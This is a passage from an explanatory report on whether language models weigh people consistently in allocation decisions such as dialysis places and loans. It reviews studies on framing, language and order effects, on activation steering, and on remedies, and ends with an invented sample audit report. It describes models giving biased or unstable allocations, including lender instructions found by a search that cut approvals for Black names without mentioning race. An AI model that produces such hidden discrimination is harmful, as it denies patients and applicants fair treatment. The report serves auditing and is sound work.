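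A second experiment is closer to practice, because it changed only the lender's instructions. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names while leaving those for White names about the same. None of the four results mentioned race. They led to the following approval rates on new applications:

| What the instructions emphasized | White names | Black names |
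| --- | --- | --- |
| "Social credibility", including name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| How well name and location fit the area's successful homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Extra scrutiny of profiles that feel atypical | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two largest gaps came from instructions that told the model to consider names, so they partly measure how closely the model follows instructions. The instructions about pedigree are more worrying because they didn't mention names, and a lender could plausibly write something similar without meaning to discriminate. An audit under the original instructions would have missed the gap produced by the pedigree instructions, so a lender needs to repeat its audit whenever it changes the instructions.

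### When a preferred outcome is the prize

Fitted utilities might also influence what a model does when nobody asks it to choose. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities for political policies and for lives saved, grouped by religion, country and animal species. These utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and topic.

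The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. For half the entries, that outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other half it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the prize.

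If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models, entries written for them should have won more often. Over 8,400 comparisons, they won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Entries compared | Wins for the entry named first |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
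| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better when prompted to, and the judges could notice the improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people, the models wrote no better than when the prompt put nothing at stake.

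The models may have no underlying motive. The utilities would then summarize answers to a questionnaire without describing anything the models try to bring about. Zhou and Ackerman lean toward this view and conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern.

Priorities might instead apply only in some contexts. A model could favor one group when asked to choose between groups, without that preference affecting its translations. Related work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarize, fits this reading. Models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

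The competition may also have been a poor test of motivation. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or their training may have taught them that the quality of a translation shouldn't depend on a prize. The results for harmful causes show that the models didn't simply ignore the sponsor, but those causes may have triggered a trained reluctance to help with anything harmful. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) raises a similar doubt about its own experiment, in which models could earn coins by giving up content they preferred. In some cases, the models may have chosen the action that paid more coins without weighing it against the content.

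A better test of allocation would let a model divide its effort between claimants. For example, the model could be given ten lookups to find missing evidence in two patients' files. If it consistently used more of them on the patient it ranks higher, the ranking would be influencing its work.

Under either reading, the result offers little reassurance to a hospital that asks a model who should get a bed, because the model's choice is the behavior that matters there. A biased ranking can still deny a patient the bed, even if the model wouldn't write a worse essay when that patient stood to benefit from it.

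### One value system or many

Two views compete to explain all these results. One is that a model has a single value system and that its answers vary around it because of noise. The other is that a model has a family of responses, each tied to a context, with no common set of weights behind them. They make different predictions:

| Test | One value system with noise | Context-bound responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
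| Ask the same question many times in two settings | The choice rates converge | They settle at different levels |
| Predict choices in one setting from choices in another | Nearly as accurate as within one setting | Clearly less accurate |
| Compare exchange rates across settings | They match, apart from sampling error | They differ, and the same setting shifts them the same way each time |

The best evidence for a single system is the 0.96 correlation across writing tasks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also concludes that its results broadly support treating models as agents with stable, measurable preferences. But it estimated them in one controlled environment, where models chose investment portfolios. Stable choices within one setting are consistent with both views, so this result doesn't help distinguish them.

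The shifts between settings are hard to explain as noise. GPT-5 mini's response to caregivers changed by nearly 80 points depending on whether its first answer was visible. In the writing tasks, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher in the video script and lower in the neutral version, compared with their own averages, whereas random errors would have moved the models in different directions.

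Direct tests of prediction also suggest that models' responses depend on context. Abels and colleagues used preferences fitted to one-off choices to predict what models would do in the final round of a game, when planning ahead no longer matters. In every game, every model earned more money for itself than predicted. The effects on partners and the environment were less consistent, though the environment often fared worse than predicted.

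Both views are therefore probably wrong in their strict form. The models seem to share a rough ranking that holds across settings, in which a life counts for more than a little money, but the weights that decide close cases depend on the setting. Allocation tasks are mostly close cases, so the context-bound view is the safer assumption for them.

A model with a single value system might still give different answers because it interprets the requests differently. For example, it might take an added sentence as a hint, or a video script as a call for an informal opinion. If so, explicit instructions should remove much of the difference. A tester could state in every version that the hospital's software adds social background automatically and that the same criteria apply to all cases. If GPT-5 mini still favored the caregiver only when it could see its earlier answer, a misread hint would be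 an unlikely explanation.

For the dialysis case, a tester could present the same 200 pairs of patients in a plain question, a waiting-list update and a reply to a doctor. The tester would fit weights to the model's choices on half of the pairs in each setting, then use them to predict its choices on the other half, both in that setting and in the other two. Suppose the weights from the plain question and those from the waiting-list update each predict 90 percent of new choices in their own setting. If the plain-question weights also predict 89 percent of new choices in the update, they are good enough for both settings. If they predict only 75 percent there, the clinic should rely on the weights from the update, because the model will decide who gets the place in that setting.

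## Making allocations steadier and reporting what remains

A clinic that finds its model weighing age differently in Spanish, or in a waiting-list update, can try to reduce the shift before relying on the model. The available remedies hold different things fixed:

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the goal as a formula | The goal | How well the model pursues it |
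| State the cost of each error | The intended trade-off | The trade-off the model makes |
| Alter the model's activations | The response to certain framings | The response to other framings, and accuracy |
| Show one expert's decisions | The standard to imitate | How the model applies it to new cases |
| Average over orders and wordings | The versions behind each decision | Close cases |
| Refer unstable cases to a person | The test for handing over a case | The person's decision |
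| Let a published rule allocate | The weights | The facts the model extracts |

### A formula instead of "fair"

Cookson and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro divide indivisible goods among people, given how much each person valued each good. They scored the divisions on envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own once one good is removed from that share. If someone values their own share at 30 and another's at 60 even without its best good, the score is at most 0.5. When the prompt asked only for a "fair" division, the models averaged between 0.17 and 0.36. They mostly gave goods to whoever valued them most, and reached 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total value. A standard algorithm that maximizes the product of the values people place on their own shares scored 1 on EF1 and reached 86 percent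 of the highest possible total.

Defining EF1 in the prompt as the meaning of fairness raised the scores, but they still fell as the researchers made some people value everything more than others did. A third prompt presented the same condition as a pure mathematics puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods. With that prompt, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini held steady, while Claude still favored total value.

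The researchers tested this gain on problems of varying difficulty, and all the prompts did worse with more people. They changed the story and the layout of the data only with the "fair" prompt, so it is unknown how much such changes would affect the puzzle prompt's results. The gain also matters less if a clinic can write its goal as a formula, because ordinary software can then usually optimize it exactly, as the standard algorithm did here. EF1 can't guide the choice of who gets a single dialysis place, because removing the place from the winner's share leaves nothing to envy, so every choice satisfies EF1. The clinic would instead need a formula that weighs age, waiting time and the chance of success.

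### Putting a cost on each mistake

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow costs stated in the prompt. GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout judged whether patients had conditions such as diabetes or heart disease, and could defer the decision. In separate requests, the models estimated the probability of illness. The researchers then estimated which costs for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the models' choices.

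Suppose a false diagnosis has a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 4 and a deferral a loss of 0.5. At a 30 percent probability of illness, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. It should diagnose the illness when the probability is above 50 percent and rule it out when the probability is below 12.5 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a triage system that may refer cases to a nurse.

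Costs that the models reported for the task in general matched only 24 to 58 percent of their decisions, depending on the model. The fitted costs matched 61 to 82 percent, but the researchers seem to have fitted them to those same decisions, which favors them in the comparison. Stating target costs in the prompt usually moved the fitted ratios in the right direction, but often too little or too far. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. The researchers tried several sets of costs in four medical domains but always used the same wording, so they did not test whether the gain holds when the prompt is reworded.

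Giving the models a probability of illness should only have informed them, but it also changed the fitted costs and raised the apparent cost of deferral. That may partly be because the prompt measured deferral by asking whether the model could make a decision, and a model given a probability has more reason to answer yes. Either way, a clinic that adds a risk score to its prompts should measure the trade-off again.

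### Removing framing effects inside the model

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to make models less sensitive to framing by changing their internal activations. They first built a benchmark called FRAGILE from 24,070 scenarios with two options each, covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal roles. Other models rewrote the scenarios in three ways:

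- Value-tinted narration emphasizes one value, so "a post with harmful ideology" might become "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- Temporal framing stresses the short-term effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other.
- Vivid framing turns one option into an action scene.

The framing was always meant to favor the option the model had originally rejected. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered each version ten times, and the majority answer counted. As a baseline, the models also answered paraphrases with no deliberate framing.

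The remedy, VALIGN, works while the model is answering and does not retrain it. A system prompt first tells the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and rely on its core values. About two thirds of the way through the network, the software then adds a vector to the activations, which the researchers recorded when they asked the model what values guide its decisions. Last, it removes the four directions in which temporal and vivid framing had changed the activations most. If h is the activation after the vector is added and v₁ to v₄ are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the result is

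h′ = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − (h·v₂)v₂ − (h·v₃)v₃ − (h·v₄)v₄

In a two-number example, if h is (3, 4) and framing affects only the second number, the result is (3, 0). The flip rates were:

| Framing and model | Paraphrase only | Framing | Framing with VALIGN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-tinted, Llama | 18.0% | 39.9% | 12.8% |
| Value-tinted, Mistral | 21.4% | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| Value-tinted, Qwen | 21.5% | 47.2% | 32.5% |
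| Temporal, Llama | 23.3% | 30.2% | 13.3% |
| Temporal, Mistral | 15.9% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Temporal, Qwen | 19.8% | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Vivid, Llama | 18.5% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Vivid, Mistral | 11.3% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Vivid, Qwen | 14.0% | 14.0% | 11.3% |

Vivid framing had no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. The other two framings had clear effects, but some of the flipped decisions may be reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, an option to fund a community's "immediate needs" was changed to fund its "enduring needs", which is a different policy. Temporal framing flipped 55 to 79 percent of triage decisions, and urgency should affect triage.

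Value-tinted narration is the closest thing to an unseen perturbation, because the four directions came only from the other two framings. Flip rates under this framing fell in all three models, though by less than five percentage points in Mistral. Removing the directions doesn't explain Llama's improvement, since its value-tinted flip rate was slightly lower without that step, at 11.9 percent. The improvement must have come from the added vector and the system prompt. In Qwen, a system prompt about values, used alone, lowered the overall flip rate from 32.3 to 22.0 percent, nearly as low as the 21.1 percent reached with the full method. That matters to anyone who uses a model through a company's API and can't edit its activations.

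VALIGN also helped Llama when the researchers combined two framings and when triage cases had three patients. In the three-patient cases, the flip rate under temporal framing fell from 83.6 to 24.2 percent. Simpler remedies did badly. Telling the models to be objective pushed overall flip rates above 50 percent. So did asking Qwen to reason first, though the 150-token limit may have cut its reasoning short. Random answers would flip half the time, so these high rates may be due more to broken answers than to framing.

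Fewer flips did not always mean better decisions. On role conflicts with an expected answer, VALIGN lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 14 points and Mistral's by 19 points under value-tinted narration, while Qwen's rose. On triage, accuracy improved slightly for every model, but Llama's was exactly 50.0 percent under both framings tested. A model that always chose the option in the same position would get the same score, with no flips, if the test included every case in both orders. A tester should therefore compare the model's choices across the two orders before crediting the method with steadier priorities.

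### Imitating one clinician

An earlier attempt used examples instead. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, chose which patient in each of 200 pairs should get the earlier clinic appointment. Three models made the same choices, then made them again after seeing Kohane's decisions on 100 other pairs. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two sets of decisions match perfectly:

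| Model | With Kohane, before | With Kohane, after | Between its own runs, before | Between its own runs, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

The examples helped GPT-4o and seem to have hurt the other two models, but each figure comes from three runs, which varied widely. The study used patients the models hadn't seen but kept the format and wording the same, so it didn't test whether any gain would hold if those changed.

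Kohane also changed the standard in a simpler task, so that patients with eye pain always came first. Examples of the new standard lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.25 to 0.17. Claude's agreement stayed at 0.31, and its runs matched one another perfectly before and after the examples. Repeating the task would therefore show that Claude was consistent, but not that it had ignored the new standard.

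### Averaging, referral and published rules

The simplest remedy is to ask several times, in both orders and several wordings, and take the majority answer. This works well when the model leans clearly one way. If it picks Patient B 80 percent of the time under every wording, two single answers disagree 32 percent of the time, but two majorities of five disagree only 11 percent of the time. If it picks Patient B 55 percent of the time, taking majorities only reduces disagreement from 50 to 48 percent. Taking the majority also can't remove a bias that all the wordings share. When Priest took the majority over three standard writing styles, decisions hardly became steadier.

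Those close cases should go to a person. A clinic could ask the model about each pair of patients four times, twice in each order, and refer any pair on which the answers differ. If the model picks one patient 55 percent of the time, this catches 87 percent of cases. It also refers 59 percent of the cases in which the model picks one patient 80 percent of the time, so the staff need time for them. It misses any bad answer that the model gives all four times.

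A third option, suggested by Cookson and colleagues, is to have a model interpret people's circumstances and a standard algorithm divide the goods. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) uses a simple version of this to check eligibility for clinical trials. For example, the model finds a patient's age, 52, in their notes, and a logic program checks it against the trial's minimum age of 18. For dialysis, the model would extract each patient's age, waiting time and chance of success, and ordinary code would apply the clinic's published weights. The order in which patients are listed then can't affect the result unless it affects the extraction.

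Mistakes in the extracted facts can still lead to wrong decisions. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) tested this division of labor on Dutch insolvency cases. In one case, all three models wrongly found no proof that a debtor knew a transaction would harm creditors, and the coded rules then reached the wrong verdict. Tests that vary wording and language are therefore still necessary, but they should compare the extracted facts.

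In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) argue for coded rules, which their company, Aethis, sells. In their system, a model drafts the rules from official texts and a logic engine applies them. The engine matched the coded benchmark on all 225 scenarios, but this was guaranteed because both used the same rules. It was also more accurate than three leading models on 949 outside legal questions, which is better evidence. The paper also shows that a prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to check every exemption separately reduced its wrongful rejections from seven to four in 68 cases, but added 20 wrongful approvals.

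### Steady answers to a disputed question

Before that change, Simpson and colleagues had repeated the seven wrongly rejected cases ten times each. Claude got all 70 answers wrong, so a test that measured only whether its answers stayed the same across repetitions would have given it a perfect score.

Those cases had a right answer, but the problem also arises when the standard itself is disputed. When Kohane instructed GPT-4o to choose whichever patient would gain more quality-adjusted life years, its runs agreed perfectly with one another, but its agreement with Kohane was only 0.09. A hospital might defend either that standard or Kohane's, though a one-day delay hardly changes anyone's life expectancy. Kohane's summary index adds the change in self-agreement to the change in agreement with Kohane, so this result got the highest score in the study even though agreement with Kohane had fallen.

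Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared models with 150 people on identical questions. Each participant was one of four pirates dividing ten items and judged whether their own share was fair. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable, and others whether the participant would keep it or swap with another pirate. Keeping it counted as judging it fair:

| | Share is acceptable | Would keep the share |
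| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25% | 46% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini look far steadier than people partly because they reject most shares under either question. The drop among people needn't be an inconsistency, since someone can find a share acceptable and still want a better one. The two models nearly always accepted a division in which nobody preferred another's share, but they accepted weaker guarantees much less often than people did. When two patients need one dialysis place, no division meets that stricter standard, because the patient who misses out would prefer the other's share. A rule that strict would therefore reject giving the place to either patient.

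The question also affected which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues analyzed the written reasoning of three models. When the models could see only their own items and were asked whether their share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they were asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already free of envy. So a clinic that asks a model "Is this allocation acceptable?" has partly chosen the standard the model will apply, perhaps without noticing.

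Training on human answers doesn't settle which standard is right either. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 on the participants' judgments, the model learned to give the most common answer. Fine-tuning on kidney decisions had similarly failed to teach models when people would flip a coin. A model that gives only the most common answer would be steadier than the people it imitates because it doesn't reproduce their disagreement.

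### A one-page report

Whatever remedy a clinic uses, it should report enough detail for readers to check its claim of stability. The sample report below covers the dialysis case, and its model and numbers are all invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | No tested change of order, wording or language shifts the choice rate by 5 points or more |
| Reason for the limit | The clinic makes about 200 such choices a year, so 5 points would change about ten |
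| Model and date | Model X, version of November 3, 2026; tested December 1–2 in the clinic's waiting-list software, with reasoning, at temperature 1 |
| Cases | 200 pairs in which the older patient has the better chance of success; 20 answers per version, half in each order |
| Formats | Forced choice, and ranking of four patients |
| Trade-off | One year of age offsets 0.60 points of success (0.63 in rankings) |
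| Noise floor | Two answers to the same question differ 30% of the time |
| Majority choices that changed | 9% when the whole test was repeated, 10% after rewording, 13% with risks of failure, 19% in Spanish |
| Smallest detectable effect | 4.2 points, with an 80% chance of detection |
| Not tested | Files in two different languages, long conversations, record lookups, ties, referrals, later versions |

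The second half of the page gives the forced-choice results. A positive shift is toward the older patient, except in the first row, where it is toward whichever patient comes first.

| Change | Shift in points (90% interval) | Points of success per year of age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the patients | +2 (−0.5 to 4.5) | Not applicable |
| English rewording | +1 (−1.5 to 3.5) | 0.57 |
| Risk of failure instead of chance of success | +3 (0.5 to 5.5) | 0.52 |
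| Spanish | −8 (−10.5 to −5.5) | 0.81 |
| Older patient's chance raised by 10 points | +14 (11.5 to 16.5) | 0.60 |

A reader can start with the last row to check whether the model is steady only because it ignores the facts. The model responded to the facts in the right direction.

The claim passes the equivalence test for order and for English rewording, because both intervals lie entirely within 5 points of zero. Rewording also changed about as many majority choices as repeating the test did, so the small average isn't the result of large shifts canceling out. The claim is unproven for risks of failure, because the interval extends to 5.5 even though the estimate is within the limit. If the estimate stayed at 3, the clinic would need about 350 pairs to settle the matter.

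The model fails in Spanish because the whole interval lies beyond the limit. In English, Patient B's 20-point lead outweighs the 25-year age gap if both patients have waited equally long. In Spanish, the age gap roughly cancels that lead, so the choice is close to a coin flip. The results therefore don't support the claim as written, but they do support a narrower one, that this version's forced choices are stable across order and the tested English wordings.

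Even the narrower claim applies only to the model version listed on the form. Simpson and colleagues ran the same insurance questions through GPT-5.4 in March and April 2026, and its accuracy rose from 96.6 to 100 percent although the model's name hadn't changed. The clinic couldn't have known about this improvement without running the test again. It should repeat a small set of the original pairs on a schedule, and run the full test whenever the repeated answers drift or the developer announces a new version.
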